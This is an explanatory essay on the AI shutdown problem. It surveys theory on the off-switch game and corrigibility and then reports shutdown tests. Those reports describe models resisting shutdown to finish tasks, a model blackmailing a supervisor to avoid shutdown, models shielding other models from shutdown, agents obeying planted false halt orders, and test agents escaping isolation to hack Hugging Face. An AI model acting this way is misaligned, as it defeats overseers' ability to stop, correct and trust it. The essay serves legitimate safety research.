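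To train agents of this kind, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified example, suppose each repeat of a length cuts the reward by another 10%. An agent that chooses the long run four times earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4. One that chooses the long run twice and the short run twice earns 3.8. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as it can in a run of that length. Simple agents learned to do this in small grid-based games.

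*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could give something up to influence when it shut down. The figures come from a post about the paper.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
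|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The near-complete success in the second row may be overstated, because a model that influences its shutdown 30% of the time on every prompt would still score zero there. Given ten independent opportunities, such a model would have only about a 3% chance of never influencing its shutdown. The results are encouraging because the training carried over to a new setting, but that setting was still a simple test of small models.

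The larger networks trained this way, which played the grid games, also scored 11% or 18% higher for usefulness than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. But the usefulness score compares an agent only with the best possible performance for the same length of run. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An agent that picks a length at random gets a perfect usefulness score but collects only 1.5 coins on average, while a conventional agent collects two. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the first agent would average 50.5 and the conventional agent would collect 100.

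Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The tax may be small for an office agent whose owner decides how long it runs. It would be a serious problem for a robot that had to look after itself, because charging its battery also lets it run longer.

### A machine that wants to shut down

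Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People would make shutdown hard for the agent to reach on its own and offer it in exchange for work. One advantage is that shutdown, though not trivial to define, is much easier to define than human flourishing. Another is that the agent stops acting once it succeeds, whereas an agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep counting them forever because it could never be quite certain that it had succeeded.

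The goal could also work as a tripwire. Engineers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might. An agent told to make pictures of cute animals, for example, might make disturbing ones until someone turned it off. They reply that this is a safe way to fail, because people can change the agent's environment and try again. People could also respond to misbehaviour by cutting the agent's computing power so far that it could neither manipulate anyone nor finish shutting down, which would make doing the work a better way to get shut down. This is a good answer if the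 worst the agent can do is make unpleasant pictures, but an agent that controls something important could cause a disaster the first time it tries to provoke a shutdown.

The agent might also build other agents that do not seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would worry about losing control of them, just as people worry about AI, and so would give them the same safe goal. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown would have that worry only while it was running, because it has no reason to care what the others do afterwards.

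The agent might also resist attempts to replace its goal, so it would accept shutdown without being fully corrigible. If training went wrong, the agent might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives an agent the primary goal of being shut down and an ordinary task as a secondary goal. The agent sits inside two digital enclosures, one inside the other, with a shutdown button between them. Engineers make the outer enclosure as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that any dangerous ability would also let the agent escape from it. For example, they might set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its primary goal immediately. An agent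 without such abilities can't reach the button, so it works on the task.

Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. The agent might delay its shutdown while it changed the world to make its plan more certain, or create other AI systems to check that it had really shut down. It might waste time looking for a way out. People might come to depend on it for years before it found the button and left them without it. Conitzer therefore suggests escape routes that an agent would either find at once or never find.

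Proving that the valve works requires four assumptions:

- for every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is enough to escape from the inner enclosure
- developers test an agent with such lesser abilities before they build a dangerous one
- that agent immediately escapes and presses the button
- people then stop building stronger agents.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. A company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and carry on, perhaps several times. Conitzer presents the valve as one tool among others, and it is still attractive in that role because it could stop a dangerous agent even if engineers had anticipated only some of the abilities that make it dangerous.

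### Do these puzzles apply to language models?

A sceptic can object that these puzzles concern ideal agents with neat preferences, while companies train language models on human writing and feedback. Nobody gives such a model a utility function in which shutdown is worth 0. It may have learned that people expect it to stop when they ask.

Thorstad makes a detailed case of this kind, using the example of a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog prefers to eat it, but once its owner says to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone has asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the shutdown button against their instructions, so it would not meet one of the conditions of Thornley's first theorem.

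Thorstad accepts that making an agent always do what people want would be difficult. But he thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one so indifferent to them that it causes a catastrophe after they have emphatically told it to stop. He makes a similar point about his dog, saying "he will not eat me". He also argues that trained models apply what they learn to new cases. For example, a model that would refuse to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes.

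The best answer to the sceptic is that Thornley's theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, even one that is not an ideal maximiser. It doesn't matter whether engineers wrote the agent's preferences or training produced them. Companies also want agents that can tell better results from worse ones and work patiently on long projects, and these qualities make the theorems troublesome. A sceptic therefore needs to say which condition a trained agent would violate, and how anyone could check that it will keep doing so. Sceptics usually point to a learned respect for people's instructions, but Thornley's doubts about whether this would be general and strong enough still apply.

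Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether anyone has given good evidence that agents will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake, and he is right that the theorems alone don't provide it. Thornley asks what would let us be confident that an agent won't resist. A company deciding whether to release a powerful agent needs an answer to Thornley's question, since good behaviour in training isn't enough to show that the agent will accept shutdown after release.

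If language models are not neat maximisers, some proposed solutions also become harder to use. Engineers cannot write a finely adjusted reward for shutdown into a model's weights. Conitzer points out that a goal in a prompt only partly determines what a language model does. A model that has learned to complete every task might delay its shutdown until it has finished the work.

Thorstad also argues that a machine could have reason to stop even if it isn't built to obey. People seldom ask a machine to stop without a reason, so the request itself gives it information. If an agent cares about avoiding a disaster and learns that people think it may be about to cause one, it could conclude for itself that it ought to stop.

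## Would an uncertain machine leave the decision to us?

A machine may have its own reason to obey a request to stop if the request gives it information. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Stuart Russell (2016), turns this idea into a small mathematical model. The machine in the model aims to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. Russell's coffee robot disables its switch because it treats its goal as certain, whereas a robot that is uncertain about the goal can have a reason to keep the switch working.

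### The players and their choices

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for the human, and has three options. It can act at once, disabling or otherwise bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

The action would be worth *u* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but she cannot give the robot a complete list of her preferences. The robot has only a set of possible values for *u*, with a probability for each. Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility.

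### Why waiting pays

Suppose the human always judges correctly, so she allows the action if *u* is positive and stops it if *u* is negative. Waiting then earns the robot max(*u*, 0), meaning the larger of *u* and 0. If E stands for the average over the possible values of *u*, weighted by their probabilities, the robot can expect E[*u*] if it acts, 0 if it switches itself off, and E[max(*u*, 0)] if it waits.

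Whatever *u* turns out to be, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

*E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)*

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). Waiting is worth 9, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which prevents an expected loss of 2. If the switch were broken, the robot would give up any amount less than 2 to repair it, whereas an agent built on utility indifference would give up nothing.

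This depends on the human's decision being related to the value of the action. If lightning had a 30% chance of switching the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth only 4.9 (0.7 × 7), and the robot would do better to act at once. The same would be true if a person pressed the switch at random.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

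*0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e*

This is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If she errs more often than that, the robot bypasses her because it expects that to serve her better. The table uses the same values of 10 and −20 but varies how sure the robot is that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Robot waits if her error rate is below | Otherwise it |
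|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% | switches itself off |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | acts |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | acts |

A robot that is 99.9% sure it is right would bypass a human who makes one mistake in 400 decisions. This can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to let the child switch it off.

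They also analysed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait is then

*variance of u × how strongly her decisions respond to u − size of the average u × chance that she overrules the robot*

The last part is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first part is what her knowledge adds, and it grows with the variance. Making the robot extremely unsure of everything would therefore increase it, but a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

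In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allowed for any kind of human error and any beliefs about *u*. They found that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

In the 90% example, the robot's decision to wait depends more on how often the human blocks good actions than on how often she allows bad ones. If she blocks a good action with probability *b* and allows a bad one with probability *m*, waiting is worth 9 − 9*b* − 2*m*. Even if she never allows a bad action, the robot will bypass her when she blocks more than about 22% of the good ones. If she never blocks a good action, the robot will wait for her even when she allows nearly all the bad ones. The robot therefore has least reason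 to defer to an overcautious supervisor, which is probably the kind most people would want in charge of a dangerous machine.

### Listening to an answer and ignoring it

The robot estimates the error rates in these sums, so it will bypass a human who never makes mistakes if it believes that she often does. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates that slight doubt about the human can be enough, using Russell's example of Rob, an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice.

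In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, which makes booking at once worth 40 and asking first worth 40.5. Rob then does better to book without asking if he thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead him. He might mishear her, or she might be lying to him or even to herself. Designers could try to build Rob to ignore these possibilities, but he would then be bad at any task that requires understanding people accurately.

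If Rob were free to decide for himself after hearing Alice's answer, he would still value it, but he would not always defer to it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, Alice errs 20% of the time and says no. The action is still about 69% likely to be good, and going ahead is worth about 0.8 on average, compared with 0 for stopping, so Rob would go ahead despite her answer.

Some machines might prefer not to learn what the human would decide. The result for a perfect human resembles a theorem by I. J. Good. He proved that an agent never expects to lose by getting free information if it maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst cases may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that machines will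 at best approximate it, and a sensible machine would allow for its own mistakes.

One could reply that a robot should sometimes overrule an unreliable human, as the toddler's car does. Neth agrees, if the robot starts with reasonable beliefs about what people want. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right starting beliefs may be just as hard.

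Neth's 1.2% figure comes from a case in which Alice can't lose much. Suppose instead that an action is 99% likely to be worth 10 and 1% likely to be worth −1,000. Acting is then worth slightly less than 0 on average, and the robot will wait unless it thinks the human is wrong nearly half the time. The model therefore gives the robot a strong reason to defer when a disaster is possible, as long as the robot recognises the possibility. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot unsure whether people would mind would have a strong reason to ask, but it might go ahead if it were convinced they wouldn't.

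### A mistake in the machine's goals

A programming error could make a machine overconfident in this way. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines such errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a machine works out what people want from what they do. CIRL is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only she knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain, as the theory requires, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing she says can change its decision. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50. This adds up to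 an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most she can gain in any case is 2. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it either.

Carey then supposes that programmers have made the machine obey the shutdown command whatever it believes. The human can order the safe action, then order shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. The human gets 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command takes effect.

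Smitha Milli, with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, proposed a partial remedy for wrong models. The machine follows orders for a trial period and checks how well it can predict them. If it predicts them badly, it defers to the human from then on. Carey replied that some errors would pass this test. For example, a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one might predict every order perfectly and then carry out the bad action each time.

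Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately from the rest of the system, and a slight incentive for the machine to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within the same theory, so he was objecting to relying on uncertainty alone.

Sign errors are easy to correct once found, but mistakes about human behaviour may be much harder to remove. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the usual methods assume a simple relationship between what people want and what they do, such as always choosing the best option or making errors of a regular kind. The real relationship is much more complex, so a machine that relies on these assumptions may draw the wrong conclusions from good evidence.

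### When there is nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky and others raised the problem of "fully updated deference". An uncertain machine defers because people know something it doesn't. But it could learn this from them and then act on it without their permission. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer, even if it has reached the wrong conclusion.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem using the example of a machine with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The programmer's reaction seems to rule out the first theory but leaves the machine unsure about the other two.

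Suppose that, by the machine's own standard, a correct guess is now worth 100 and a wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 50 on average. If people left to themselves would achieve something worth 60 under either theory, the machine should let them switch it off. But suppose it can instead resist, find out which theory is correct and act on it, with a total loss of 5. It can then expect 95, so it resists. Since it can foresee this calculation, it may start protecting itself before anyone tries to switch it off.

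If people wanted one of the two products, they would end up with it. The danger is that they want something else, which the machine's method of interpreting their behaviour does not include as a possibility. Asking more questions would then only make the machine more certain of a wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a robot with other ways to learn about the human's wishes may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

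Russell replied to the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky reported by Astral Codex Ten. He argued that giving a machine a method for learning what people want is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences, but said that a method that learned the wrong preferences would give the machine no reason to accept shutdown. Russell also maintained that the machine would eventually let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

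Russell's argument is convincing if the machine's method of learning what people want works. The machine then gets closer to their wishes as it learns, so they lose little when it stops deferring to them. But people need an off switch mainly when the method is wrong and nobody has noticed, and Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger in that case. Uncertainty may still be useful while a machine is learning, especially if cooperating with people is its best way to learn. That would give developers some time to find their mistakes, though they could not work out from the theory how much.

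### When each side knows something different

Even a machine that knew exactly what people wanted might need to consult them, because they could know facts about the world that it didn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues studied a human and an assistant with the same goal but different information.

In their example, the assistant has some code that will delete files from the human's computer. Only she knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

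| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to stop the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human can then stop new code from crashing version 1.0, and the average rises to 1.75. So under the best plan, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

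If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly every time, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything it knows. Both conditions may be unrealistic for a machine that takes in far more than a person can read.

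Smaller improvements in what the human can see or what the assistant can tell her may lead it to leave fewer decisions to her. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait for her decision if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so she is better off but makes fewer of the decisions. Allowing the assistant to send a slightly wider range of messages can have the same effect.

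Asking also takes time, which the basic game ignores. When the robot was 90% sure, waiting raised its expected payoff by 2, so it would not ask if the penalty for asking were larger than that. At 99%, even a penalty of 0.3 would be too large. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for overseeing, and illustrates a problem with asking about everything. If a machine asks every time, instead of only when it has doubts, the human can't tell from its questions which proposals it doubts, and she may stop a good one.

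### What the machine has to want

The off-switch game shows that a machine can pursue a goal intelligently and still have its own reason to let people stop it. For this to hold, the machine must want only what the human wants, be unsure what that is, and regard the human's decision as good evidence about it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with limited reasoning ability and similarly find that the machine will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

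The model assumes the machine has this motive, but nobody knows how to give it to a neural network reliably. Astral Codex Ten points out that training has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human wishes. People's wishes also conflict and change from day to day, so there may be no single utility function for a machine to discover. Russell objected that the training problem applies only to deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and that engineers can write other kinds of program with explicit goals. That leaves a way to build such a machine, but it doesn't help much with the systems companies now sell. A language model may ask what its user wants before acting, but it could have learned this habit without having the goal the proof requires.

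*The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces the built-in uncertainty with something closer to ordinary training, in which the machine learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. The original game is a special case of this setup. However, such a machine has a reason to ask only if the rewards have taught it to ask in the right situations.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead adds a separate shutdown command to a game of this kind, as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Designers could combine the two approaches, relying on uncertainty for everyday questions, such as whether to book a hotel, and on the command when the machine has misunderstood what people want. The shutdown problem would remain, because the command would have to work even on a machine that was sure it was right.

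## What tests of shutdown have found

Theory alone can't settle whether a trained model would resist shutdown, so researchers have tried stopping some. They usually give a model a task, tell it partway through that it is about to be shut down, and record what it does. Several models have failed such tests, and most of the argument is about why. A model might have a drive to survive, be trying to finish its task, or doubt that the order is genuine.

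### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these experiments. Its researchers Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported it in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025; journal version 2026). They gave thirteen leading models a short list of easy maths problems on a computer. The models had to request each new problem, and partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

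According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since they had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Their response to being asked to allow shutdown is more informative. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this kept it from finishing the task, and to 2% when the message put allowing shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

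Models also resisted more when Palisade put the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came in the user's message. This is odd, because the developer's instructions are supposed to take precedence. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs with the instruction in its system prompt.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) ran their own version of the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade. The model failed if it did anything except immediately make the next request, even if it only looked around first or tried to save its work. The table gives the results, each from 1,000 runs.

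| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received two instructions from the same person, with no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply without advance notice, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It failed less often with advance notice, but 89% of those failures included the same reasoning.

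A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, checked both results on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, somewhat less often than Palisade had found, and never with DeepMind's. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with one as high as about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a company that interrupted a million runs a year would see resistance in about 3,000 of them.

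Palisade largely agreed with DeepMind about the cause. It replied that it thought the models resisted in order to finish the task, and that it had never claimed they wanted to survive. But it pointed out that even its strongest instruction had not stopped every model from resisting. It added that anyone who searches long enough can find wording that removes a particular behaviour, whereas it had come across the resistance on about its second attempt. It also accepted that this kind of experiment can show that a behaviour occurs without showing why.

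Some of these instructions were hardly ambiguous. In the BlueDot replication, o4-mini sometimes refused to allow shutdown even though its system prompt said to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". DeepMind's results are strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive, because a few sentences of instruction would be unlikely to remove one. They are less reassuring about agents doing real tasks, because someone has to think of those sentences in advance. An unfinished task was enough to make the models resist shutdown, as instrumental convergence predicts.

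Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes. He argues that no model was about to do serious harm, that this was a single study of a single task, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions removed it. The first two points are right. The third depends on which runs one counts, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until the user told them not to, and o4-mini still resisted fairly often when the instruction was in its system prompt.

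### Blackmail, and protecting other models

In a test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic also tested a version in which the models had no assigned goal and the replacement system would have exactly the same priorities. Most of the models still used blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or that they didn't believe the claim about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives. Explicit instructions against such behaviour did not reliably prevent it.

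This is better evidence for a drive to survive than Palisade's experiment, because the models had no unfinished task to protect. But the emails gave them a deadline and a damaging secret about the one person who could stop the shutdown, as in a thriller. A model trained on many thrillers might continue the story without having any drive to survive. The test shows that models can behave this way, which matters to anyone giving them access to private emails, but it is a poor guide to how often they would.

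Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. They wrote that all seven defied their instructions and "went to extraordinary lengths to preserve" the other model. This count doesn't show how often each model did so.

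The usual explanations don't fit this result well, because the models weren't protecting themselves and they failed to carry out the task they had been given. They may have learned from human writing that it is wrong to let a colleague come to harm, though that is only a guess. Whatever the cause, the finding is a concern for companies that use one AI system to monitor another, because a monitor that protects the other system may not report a reason to shut that system down.

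### Interrupting agents at work

All these experiments rely on a few invented situations, which models may recognise as tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead turns ordinary work into shutdown tests. It takes a recording of an agent working on a task, cuts it off partway through, inserts an order to stop, and asks a model to continue from there. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems on shutdown have featured in the debate, co-wrote the paper.

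The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature, a code that only the trusted operator could have produced. Biyani and colleagues counted it as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or went on issuing commands for the task. The test program did not carry out these commands.

The tests used 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and coding assistants). The six kinds of order included a plain "stop now", a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten interruption points for each order and seven models, there were 63,000 tests.

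Across all the models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table's last column comes from a separate experiment with false orders.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | False orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5 |
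| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. Palisade gave its models a chance to interfere with the shutdown, whereas the models in these tests could only respond to an order. A model's behavior in one setting is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. Qwen was thirteen times as likely to disobey on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench.

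Even models from one company can differ greatly. In a smaller trial, Biyani and colleagues tested nineteen models once on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks, giving them the plain order to stop and no way to check it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 disobeyed in 44% of cases, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 always stopped.

### Why the agents carried on

A separate AI model sorted the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the order suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant replies and said that the task came first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in more than half of such replies. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 26% and called the order suspicious in 21%.

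Some agents treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry. When Kimi was told that its budget was almost gone, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other disobedient replies look like mistakes. In nearly half the replies that disobeyed "stop now" on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone. Almost all the disobedience to that order came from Qwen, so Qwen's 6.1% in the table is probably higher than its rate of deliberate disobedience.

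None of the eight questions used to sort the replies asked whether the agent wanted to keep existing. A reply in which the agent said it did would probably have been sorted under "other", which made up between 5% and 12% of the replies. The reason an agent gives may also not be its real one, and a reply that gives no reason doesn't rule out any motive.

The timing and wording of the orders give some independent evidence that agents disobeyed because they were trying to finish something useful. On SWE-bench, the rate of disobedience rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, when agents had less left to do. In all three settings, they disobeyed least when told that someone had cancelled the task, though the orders also differed in other ways.

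Qwen's behaviour on Terminal-Bench looks more like suspicion. It disobeyed 21.6% of orders given near the start of the work and 2.9% of those given near the end, and it called later orders suspicious less often. When it asked for a check and learned that the order was genuine, it disobeyed 1.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% without confirmation. Qwen chose whether to ask, so the check may not account for the whole difference, but doubt about the order probably explains part of such a large gap.

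### Orders that nobody can verify

Biyani and colleagues had earlier given the same orders as plain text with no signature to check, and Qwen failed to comply on Terminal-Bench 47.5% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11.7% in the table, because an empty or garbled reply counted as non-compliance without the check but as no decision with it.

A fairer comparison is how often each model did not stop, whatever the reason. Removing the check raised this rate from 26% to 47.5% for Qwen, from about 6% to 29% for Kimi, and from 6% to 23% for Fable 5. It lowered the rate for DeepSeek from about 28% to 7%, so the extra procedure seems to have confused that model more than it helped.

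A model can have good reason to doubt an unsigned order, because agents read web pages, files and messages written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents would obey such instructions by planting a false emergency halt in data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, 32 times for each model. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 orders, and Qwen obeyed none.

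Models that readily obeyed real orders were often the easiest to stop with a false one. Suppose a company sends its agents 100 genuine orders that they cannot verify, and attackers plant 100 false ones. At the Terminal-Bench rates, Gemini would fail to obey about 4 of the real orders and would obey about 81 of the false ones. Fable 5 would fail to obey 23 real orders and obey 3 false ones, while Qwen would fail to obey 47 or 48 real orders and obey no false ones. DeepSeek would do fairly well on both counts, failing to obey about 7 real orders and obeying about 16 false ones. These figures are rough, since 32 trials is a small sample and all the false orders used the same wording.

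False stop orders can do damage. If one line in a file could halt a company's security agents, an attacker could use it just before breaking in. Signing the orders helps only if the model verifies the signature before obeying. GPT-5.6-Sol verified only 7% of the genuine orders on Terminal-Bench but obeyed nearly all of them, which would leave it vulnerable to forged ones. But an agent that obeyed only signed orders would ignore a bystander who saw the danger first and had no key to sign with.

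*ShutdownMod* also doesn't test whether agents try to prevent a stop order from being sent, the behaviour that worried the theorists most. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as perfectly compliant. The agents' goals in the tests all came from their instructions, so an agent that had acquired its own goals in training might behave differently.

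### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, some agents went well beyond what the company had authorised. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

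In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) treats this as evidence that AI systems now act outside the laboratory, as well as in it, against the mechanisms meant to hold or halt them. That is true of the mechanisms meant to hold them, but Perez's account doesn't describe any agent refusing an order to stop or undoing a shutdown. Hugging Face blocked an attack from outside, which doesn't test whether an agent will stop when its operator tells it to. It is unknown whether any of the agents would have resisted such an order.

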